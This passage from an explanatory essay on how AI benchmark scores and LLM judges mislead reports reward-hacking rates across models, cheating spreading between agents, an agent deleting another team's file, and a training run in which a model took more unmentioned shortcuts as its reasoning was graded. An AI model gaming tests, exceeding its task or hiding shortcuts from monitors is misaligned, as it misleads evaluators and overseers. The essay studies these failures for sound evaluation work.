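The averages in Kouremetis's study correspond to a c of about 21%. A model that honestly solves 50% of the tasks and cheats at that rate would pass 60.4%, more than an honest model that solves 60%.

When several agents work together, cheating can also spread between them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour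 cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A cheat that spreads across questions also makes the usual error bars too narrow, because the passes are not independent and a hundred of them may come from a single shortcut. Grouped questions narrow the error bars in the same way.

### How often different models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test covers reward hacking by 20 models. The reward-hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

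The table gives some of the rates. Those for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), and the one for Claude Opus 5 is from Faisal:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
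| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of models with similar scores means little, because Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a financial interest in good relations with them, but it pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest.

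These rates don't translate directly into points on a benchmark. A model with a rate of 62.8% can't cheat on a test that gives it no opportunity, and cheating that damages someone else's files may not raise any score. The rates do show that Hardt's condition, that scores are inflated about equally across models, can fail badly for agents. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on the coding test DeepSWE in September. I know of no evidence that it cheated there, but with a gap that small and a cheating rate that high, someone would have to read the logs before comparing the two scores.

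Developers can train a model to get a low cheating rate, as they can with other test results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes this point about the alignment benchmarks that companies report, which measure whether models behave as their developers intend. It is hard to tell whether training improved a model's behaviour in general or only its scores on those benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data. This protects against memorised answers, but a developer can still train a model on similar scenarios.

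## Failures that an average score hides

An average score can hide a serious failure even when contamination and cheating haven't inflated it. Suppose a bank's chatbot always answers 98 of 100 common questions correctly and always gets the other two wrong. It scores 98%. A chatbot that makes random mistakes on one answer in fifty also averages 98%, but its customers can usually get the right answer by asking again.

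An average also counts every error equally, no matter how much harm the error does. If one medical answer in a thousand recommends a dangerous dose, the score falls by 0.1 points, the same amount as for a wrong date.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measures how often models fail at things that people find easy. The test has 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the names, wording or image but keep the logic. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

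The usual score is the share of answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues add a strict score, the chance that a model gets 16 answers right without a miss, four to each question in a family. They estimate it from the six answers. If c of the six are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four answers from c. The result is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The family's score is the product of the results for its four questions, so one wrong answer out of 24 cuts it from 1 to 1/3.

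This table gives some of the results, in percent:

| Model | One try | Four tries on one question, all right | Sixteen tries across a family, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
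| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The strict score also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points on the strict score, although 4.4 of those points came from safety refusals rather than wrong answers.

Any model that makes occasional errors will score lower when it has to answer each question correctly all 16 times. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its strict score would be about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. It was wrong four times out of four on about 2.1% of questions, which accounts for nearly all of its 2.2% error rate. So GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model on the test, gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong almost every time.

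The strict score alone doesn't show whether a model's errors fall on the same few questions. For a given number of errors, the score is higher when they do, because fewer families are affected. GPT-6.2 Sol had a lower strict score than Astra but was slightly more likely to find the right answer at least once in four tries. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

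A tester who asks only one version of a question can easily miss the failure. For the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the question families with any wrong answer, the model erred on only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly all six times. The original question was no more likely to be the one it got wrong than any of its variants.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 97.5% on maths and symbol tasks but 69.9% on vision, so its overall score of 80.5% is a poor guide to how well it would read photographed forms.

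These figures don't measure everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven earlier models had got wrong. People were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, but nobody tested them on 16 tries. If their mistakes were random, they would get all 16 right only about 21% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can score high on average and still have failures that recur. It doesn't show how serious such failures are in practice, because an error such as miscounting mugs does no harm.

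Averaging over grading criteria can hide a difference in the same way. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of an AI agent for industrial maintenance. The agent's overall marks were similar with reasoning on and off, but 92% of its answers met the standard for clarity with reasoning on, compared with 61% with it off. The test covered only 40 scenarios and one small model.

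### Two models with the same reported failure rate

So far the grades themselves have been right. A judge that misses some failures creates a different problem, which is worst when it misses more of one model's failures than another's. The failure rate that a tester reports is:

reported rate = true failure rate × share caught + (1 − true failure rate) × false-alarm rate

Suppose model A fails 2% of the time and the judge catches half of its failures. Model B fails 1% of the time and the judge catches them all. The judge also flags 1% of each model's good answers by mistake. With 10,000 answers from each model, the tester gets:

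| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 200 | 100 |
| Failures the judge catches | 100 | 100 |
| Good answers it flags by mistake | 98 | 99 |
| Failures the tester reports | 198 | 199 |

Both models appear to fail about 2% of the time, but A actually fails twice as often as B. Scoring a million answers would only make the false tie look more certain.

Checking the flagged answers by hand wouldn't help either, because the tester would find 100 real failures for each model. A's other 100 failures are among the 9,802 answers that the judge passed. A tester who read 300 of those answers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the failures.

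Testers tend to check the answers a judge marks wrong, since there are fewer of them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Gemini model graded answers against a key, and a Claude model then reviewed those marked wrong. The review suggested that about 3% of them might be right, which is good evidence that Gemini rarely marked right answers wrong. Kelly and colleagues report no such review of the roughly 53,000 answers that Gemini accepted. A judge with a key is less likely to accept wrong answers, but the published figures don't show how often this one did.

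Whether real judges are as uneven as the one in the example depends on the judge and the task, but at least one experiment found a much bigger gap. On the coding test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5, acting as judge, passed its own failed answers about 20 times as often as it passed those of unrelated models. It is reasonable to expect some of the same bias in safety tests that use a model judge, but this is an inference. Confirming it would require people to label several models' answers, including those the judge passed.

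A low overall reliability is a warning sign, but it doesn't show which models' failures a judge misses. Patel and colleagues report that on one maintenance benchmark a model judge's reliability was 0.61, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts on the same 30 scenarios. A judge could reach 0.61 by making mistakes equally often for every model, which would make the models harder to tell apart without favouring any of them.

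### What the judge has to see

Judges miss some kinds of error more often than others partly because some errors can't be detected from the answer alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that had to answer from three retrieved passages. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that it couldn't tell from the passages, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it flagged the error when it also received the passages.

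Kumar and colleagues measured how access to the source affects judges' scores on several public datasets. On one of them, LLM-AggreFact, they used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items that the judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge did far worse without the source than the cheapest did with it, despite costing 10 to 17 times as much.

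This suggests that two equally unreliable models could get different scores. If one model's mistakes are garbled sentences and the other's are fluent claims that contradict the source, a judge without the source will catch far more of the garbled sentences. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they varied the judge's input and not the model it graded. But models tend to become more fluent as they improve, and a judge that only detects clumsy errors would overstate the improvement.

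The judge doesn't need the whole source, and some additions make it less precise. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article, probably because an article can be summarised well in many ways and the judge counted differences from the reference as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

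The researchers, who work at a company called Hosho, tested 81 numerical predictions, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set in advance. The benefit of the source is among the firmer results because it was large for all three judges.

### Mistakes that judge and model share

A judge with all the relevant material can still misread it in the same way as the model it grades. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on one spatial reasoning question, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three questions in the family produced only 11 wrong answers in total. A judge without an answer key would have to solve the same question and would probably fail too.

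When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, which makes the problem harder for a judge to notice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on HELM, a large collection of public benchmarks. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement.

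Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

shared error = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 2.9%, so the second model misses about 29% of the first one's errors instead of 5%.

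Choosing a checker from a different model family did not reliably reduce shared errors when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets. They used simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to determine whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

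The formula shows why the benefit was so small. In the example above, replacing the checker with one from another family would lower the correlation to 0.26. But if the new checker accepts 7% of false claims instead of 5%, the shared error falls only from 2.9% to 2.7%. A checker's accuracy matters at least as much as its family. The earlier advice to keep models from judging their relatives still holds, because it concerns favouritism, and Gorbett and colleagues had every model judge the same fixed claims rather than each other's writing. They expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's writing.

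A tester can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. For example, the tester can ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also accept the true one. The check detects those 6 shared errors. It misses the other 4, where both models accept only the false claim, because without the right answers this looks the same as both accepting only the true one. In the models' written verdicts, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes.

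Adding more judges doesn't remove the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human label, and 8 and 4 in two others. If the judges' errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The judges may have failed together because some items were hard, so the result doesn't show that they share a particular flaw. A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised model built for grading and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and unclear grading conventions, but the data couldn't separate them.

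The evidence that models share mistakes is strong. The resulting increase in a particular model's score is harder to estimate, because it depends on how many of that model's mistakes the judge would also make.

### When optimisation hides the fault

Developers use a judge's scores both to measure models and to decide which changes to keep. A search for higher scores will find changes that benefit from the judge's mistakes as readily as it finds real improvements.

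*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an LLM judge of computer code and kept the version whose 1-to-5 ratings came closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program chose the placeholder version as the best so far. In another case, agents passed 100% of a test by finding stored answers, when their true capability was 68%. These are one engineer's reports from small test sets, so the numbers don't generalise, but the faults were real and they improved the scores.

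Feedback from a judge can also make the answers themselves worse. Kumar and colleagues had a judge criticise a model's answers without seeing the instructions, then had the model revise them. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the researchers told the model only to revise, with no criticism, the share rose to 87%. Hiding the whole task from the judge is unrealistic, but the share fell nearly as much when the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, which can happen when those are in a separate system prompt.

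Training data can make a model's answers more like those a judge model scores highly, even if nobody uses the judge's scores to develop the model. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one. If the stronger model or a closely related one later judges the new model, it may favour answers that resemble its own, which researchers call preference leakage. A rule against models judging themselves wouldn't prevent this, because the two models can have different names and developers.

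A tester can check for preference leakage by training two copies of a model, each on answers from a different teacher model, and having both teachers judge both copies. If there is leakage, each teacher would score its own student higher. This is plausible because a student can learn its teacher's preferences as well as its mistakes. The teacher would then give the student credit for the mistakes it copied, because it is the judge least likely to detect them.

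Penalising a fault that people can see works better but may not eliminate it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that several undesirable habits became much rarer in a counselling model once training penalised them, though the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end of training. At those rates they would hardly affect an average score.

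Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning a fault. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) describes a small training run in which the model's written reasoning affected its reward. Google analysed the run, which wasn't part of any released model, to estimate the effect of such training.

A passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that during the run, features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who searched the reasoning for those words would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

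If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in telltale wording would therefore greatly exaggerate the drop in openly discussed shortcuts, perhaps because the model used fewer of those words each time it mentioned one.

Google's explanation is supported by a comparable run in which the reasoning no longer affected the reward, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often throughout. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model less open about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that such training caused more shortcuts, since models often find more of them as training goes on. Because this was a single small run, the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

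Other research fits the idea that the training method affects how openly a model cheats. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared models that learned to exploit a grader through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, with models that exploited it because a program had optimised their prompts. The optimised prompts often described the trick explicitly, while the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning.

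Other companies have let written reasoning affect the reward by accident, and this doesn't always do measurable harm. Anthropic exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the reward in training that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. OpenAI had a similar accident and published evidence that its models' reasoning was still useful for monitoring. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

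## Checking model grades against human labels

A tester can't tell from a judge's grades alone how many failures the judge missed. To find out, the tester can have people label a small random sample of the same answers, then use the differences between the two sets of grades to correct the judge's score on the unlabelled answers.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Medical researchers have the same problem with imperfect tests for a disease, and their usual correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. The correction requires the judge's sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of good answers it doesn't flag). The false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity.

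To solve the earlier formula for the reported, or observed, failure rate, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) first groups the terms that contain the true rate:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Moving the last term to the other side and dividing gives the misclassification formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

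In the earlier example, models A and B both appeared to fail about 2% of the time, because the judge caught half of A's failures and all of B's. The formula recovers the real difference:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed failure rate | 1.98% | 1.99% |
| Sensitivity | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Observed rate + specificity − 1 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
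| True failure rate | 2% | 1% |

In practice the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from human labels, which is hard when failures are rare. A random sample of 500 answers from model A contains only about 10 failures, of which the judge catches about 5. With so few, the corrected failure rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Counting the human-labeled failures in the sample gives a standard error of about 0.6 points, so here the tester would do better to ignore the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* provides a confidence interval for the corrected rate and a way to allocate the labels that shortens it.

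### Error rates measured on another model

A tester could save a lot of labelling by measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model. This works if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right, not on which model wrote it.

It fails in the example. With the error rates measured on model B, A's corrected failure rate is 0.0098 / 0.99, or about 1%, so A again looks as good as B. Pooling the labels from both models doesn't help, because both models' corrected failure rates are then about 1.5%.

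When two models share the same error rates, the specificity in the numerator cancels out of the comparison:

corrected gap = observed gap / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, the divisor is between 0 and 1, so the correction widens the gap but never changes which model is ahead. If the judge has put the wrong model first, the correction increases the error.

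This happened when Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the different methods estimated Gemma's lead as follows, in points:

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
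| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for Qwen and 1.09 for Gemma, and a sum of 1 is no better than guessing. Dividing the observed gap of −12.7 by 0.38, the amount by which Qwen's sum exceeds 1, gives about −33. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful.

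Fiedler recommends checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models before applying the same rates to both. That is sensible, but a small check can miss a difference that matters. On maths questions, where the two models were practically tied, the check found no clear difference in error rates, yet the formula with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

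### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average grade directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and colleagues published it in 2023. The judge grades all of a model's answers, and people label a random sample of them. For each labelled answer the tester subtracts the judge's grade from the human one, then adds the average difference to the judge's overall mean:

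corrected score = judge's mean on all answers + mean of (human grade − judge's grade) on labelled answers

Suppose the judge accepts 82% of a model's 10,000 answers, and people label 500 of these with the following results:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 365 | 15 | 380 |
| People reject | 35 | 85 | 120 |
| Total | 400 | 100 | 500 |

The judge accepted 82% of all the answers. On the sample, it accepted 80% and people accepted 76%, so the corrected score is 82% minus 4 points, or 78%. The human labels alone would have given 76%. The judge's lower acceptance rate on the sample suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest, and the method adjusts for this.

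A lenient judge raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average. The corrected score is therefore unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are correct. In this example, its standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 using the human labels alone.

A poor judge can add more noise than it removes. A refined version of the method therefore gives the judge's grades less weight when they are less closely related to the human ones. If the judge is useless, its grades get a weight of zero, and the estimate is the average of the human labels.

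The gain depends on the correlation between the judge's grades and the human ones. With the best weight, and however many answers the judge grades:

value of each human label ≤ 1 / (1 − correlation²)

At a correlation of 0.7, each human label is worth about two, since 1 / (1 − 0.49) is 1.96. The correlation in the table is 0.71, so the 500 labels are equivalent to about 1,000 at best. This saving is modest even though the judge agreed with people on 90% of the sample. Each label would be worth 1.3 at a correlation of 0.5 and 5.3 at 0.9.

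The judge saves fewer human labels when failures are rare. It catches all of model B's failures, but half of the B answers it flags are false alarms, so its grades have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the human labels. For model A the correlation is about 0.5. To show with 95% confidence that A fails more often than B, a tester would need about 1,130 human labels per model without the judge and about 760 with it.

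People must label answers from each model under test, so comparing ten models with 500 labels each takes 5,000 labels. In Fiedler's biology comparison, prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overestimated the lead, and the interval it gave just missed the true value.

### A judge no better than the model it grades

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are, no unbiased correction of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A tester who would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, even if the judge grades a million answers.

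The paper shows that when grades are simply right or wrong, no unbiased method can beat prediction-powered inference with the best weight. The correlation between model grades and human labels therefore limits how well any unbiased method can do. The paper also shows that for a judge like this, the squared correlation can't exceed one half.

The reason is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to find. Take a model that fails on 100 of 1,000 answers, and a judge that gives the wrong verdict on 100. The value of a label depends on which mistakes the judge makes:

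| The judge's 100 mistakes | Answers it flags | Real failures among them | Value of each label, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 200 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Half false alarms, half missed failures | 100 | 50 | 1.25 |
| All missed failures | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The judge is right 90% of the time in every row, including the last, where it accepts everything and so catches no failures. Even in the best case, half of its flags are wrong. The value gets closer to two as failures become rarer, but never exceeds it.

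This matters most for the newest models, which testers most need to measure and which may be better than any available judge. A judge that is worse than the models it grades can rank them in reverse order. Suppose several new models take a yes-or-no test, and the judge marks their answers against its own. If the new models are right wherever the judge is right, they differ only on questions the judge got wrong. The judge marks every correct answer to those questions as a mistake, so the best model gets the lowest score.

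In practice, the gain was usually below the limit of two. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MMLU and MT-Bench, and a human label combined with model grades was worth less than two human labels alone, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Even GPT-4 didn't reach two when it judged Llama 3 70B, a weaker model. These models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are involved.

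The limit doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A judge with a reference answer or the source document may make far fewer mistakes than the model it grades. If it makes half as many, each human label can be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. Testers can therefore save more labels by giving the judge better material than by having it grade more answers. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no also helped slightly in the MMLU tests.

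### Error rates known only within bounds

With few human labels, estimates of the judge's error rates can be very inaccurate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of this problem by restricting those rates to a plausible range.

Their method has three unknowns: the model's failure rate, the judge's sensitivity and the judge's false-alarm rate. A program searches for the values that make all the observed grades most probable, including those on unlabelled answers, while keeping the judge's error rates within bounds. The bounds normally come from the same human labels. For model A, where the judge caught 5 of 10 labelled failures, the 75% interval for sensitivity runs from about 34% to 66%. More labels narrow the interval.

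A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, and the estimate is then biased. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for less random error. In their tests, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative.

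These are best cases, and a 30% lower mean squared error makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. The gains were largest when labels were scarce, which is when testers most need help. A tester could also take the bounds from earlier tests of the same judge, but if those tests were on other models, the bounds may exclude the right value for the new model.

### Validation protocols

Most testers will want a simpler routine. Norman and colleagues propose a minimum validation protocol with five steps to complete before relying on a judge:

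1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, beside the raw agreement with people.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items at temperature 0, with stored replies switched off.
4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If its agreement with itself exceeds 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

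The fourth step is especially useful. Llama 3.3 70B would have passed the fifth step despite doing very badly on the benchmark that has correct answers. The protocol also takes little extra work, because public benchmarks already have human labels. But it sets no minimum kappa, so testers have to decide how much agreement is enough.

A judge can also do well on all five steps and still miss half of one model's failures, because none of the steps involves the models being compared. Fiedler's checklist covers this better, since testers who follow it report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and state whether they used the same error rates for several models.

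*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google published guidance in October 2026. Google advises testers to repeat the grading to see how much the scores vary, to measure agreement with human experts using statistics that correct for chance, and to use several judges. It also warns that raw agreement is misleading when most of the test answers are good. If 95 of 100 answers are good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the five failures, and its kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, is zero.

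One recommended way to use several judges is to have each grade a separate criterion, such as accuracy or tone, which should make it harder for polished writing to raise the accuracy score. Another is to have at least two models grade the same output and compare their verdicts, which Google says can reveal problems without immediate human review. Disagreement can do that, but agreement is much less informative. Han and Kim cite an Arena analysis of 1,460 battles in which twelve models acted as judges. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of the voters who disagreed were probably careless or had unusual tastes, but a tester without human labels can't tell how many.

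Developers often use human labels to improve the judge as well as to check it. A guide from Chrome for Developers, *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, recommends rewriting the judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match the human ones, then testing it on new inputs. The new inputs are needed because, after many rewrites, some of the agreement on the original labels will be luck, just as it is when a developer keeps adjusting a model to a benchmark.

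*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators on a given task, using only a modest number of labelled examples. In the paper's experiments with six models on ten datasets, models sometimes passed the test, and the result depended on the model and the prompt.

### Arena's AutoEval scores

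AutoEval, which Arena (2026) announced on July 30, uses human votes on earlier models to predict a new model's score. It relies on a reward model, which Arena trained on millions of votes to predict which answers people will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a single number.

To score a new model, Arena takes real prompts and answers from its site and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model scores both answers, and the difference becomes a fractional vote:

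vote for A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A's answer scores 0.4 higher, A gets about 60% of the vote and B gets 40%. Arena then combines these votes with human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. The whole process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" on the leaderboard until enough people have voted on the new model.

To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released later. The predicted scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. In a test on more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when they were more than 15 points apart.

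This is strong evidence because the models tested were newer than the training data. The test also shows that AutoEval can detect small differences, since voters barely notice a gap of 10 points. For text, Arena found that the reward model predicted votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.

But AutoEval does not correct for the reward model's bias toward or against a new model at launch, because people haven't voted on that model yet. The reward model may misjudge how people will react to an unfamiliar writing style, for example. Later human votes correct this, but most model-judged benchmarks have no such correction.

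Arena also suggests using AutoEval to choose the most promising models from a large pool before live testing. This creates another selection effect, because the highest scorers tend to be models that the reward model overrates. Fresh human votes are free of that error but still reflect the voters' taste for style, which the reward model has learned to predict.

### Errors in the answer key

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. If people wrongly reject 3% of all the answers, the corrected score will be 3 points too low, and collecting more labels will narrow the error bars without removing that bias.

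MMLU shows how common such errors can be. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and for years nearly every developer reported a score on it. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 of the questions by hand, 100 from each subject. They called the corrected set MMLU-Redux and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they checked. The errors included wrong answers in the key, unclear questions, and questions with more than one right answer.

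If all of these were wrong answers in the key, a model that got every question right would score about 93.5%. The effect is small for a model that scores 60%. Near the top of the scale, a model may lead by 1 or 2 points only because it matches the key's wrong answers more often, much as with the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified.

### The limits of expert graders

Paid experts may still disagree. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) recruited 47 people with experience in finance, marketing, business or product management. These experts wrote 413 realistic tasks for European executives and graded six models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. Two experts independently graded every answer, using general ratings out of 5 and a checklist of 5 to 10 points that a good answer should cover.

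The two experts' ratings had a correlation of only 0.29. On the checklist it was 0.52, probably because whether an answer mentions a particular point is less a matter of taste. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of k graders shows how much this matters:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between two graders. To grade a single answer with a reliability of 0.8, a tester would need about ten experts for the ratings but only four for the checklist. One expert took about 5 hours to grade all six answers to a task, or 50 minutes per answer, so ten experts would spend a combined 8 hours or more on each answer. The whole study took more than 4,000 hours.

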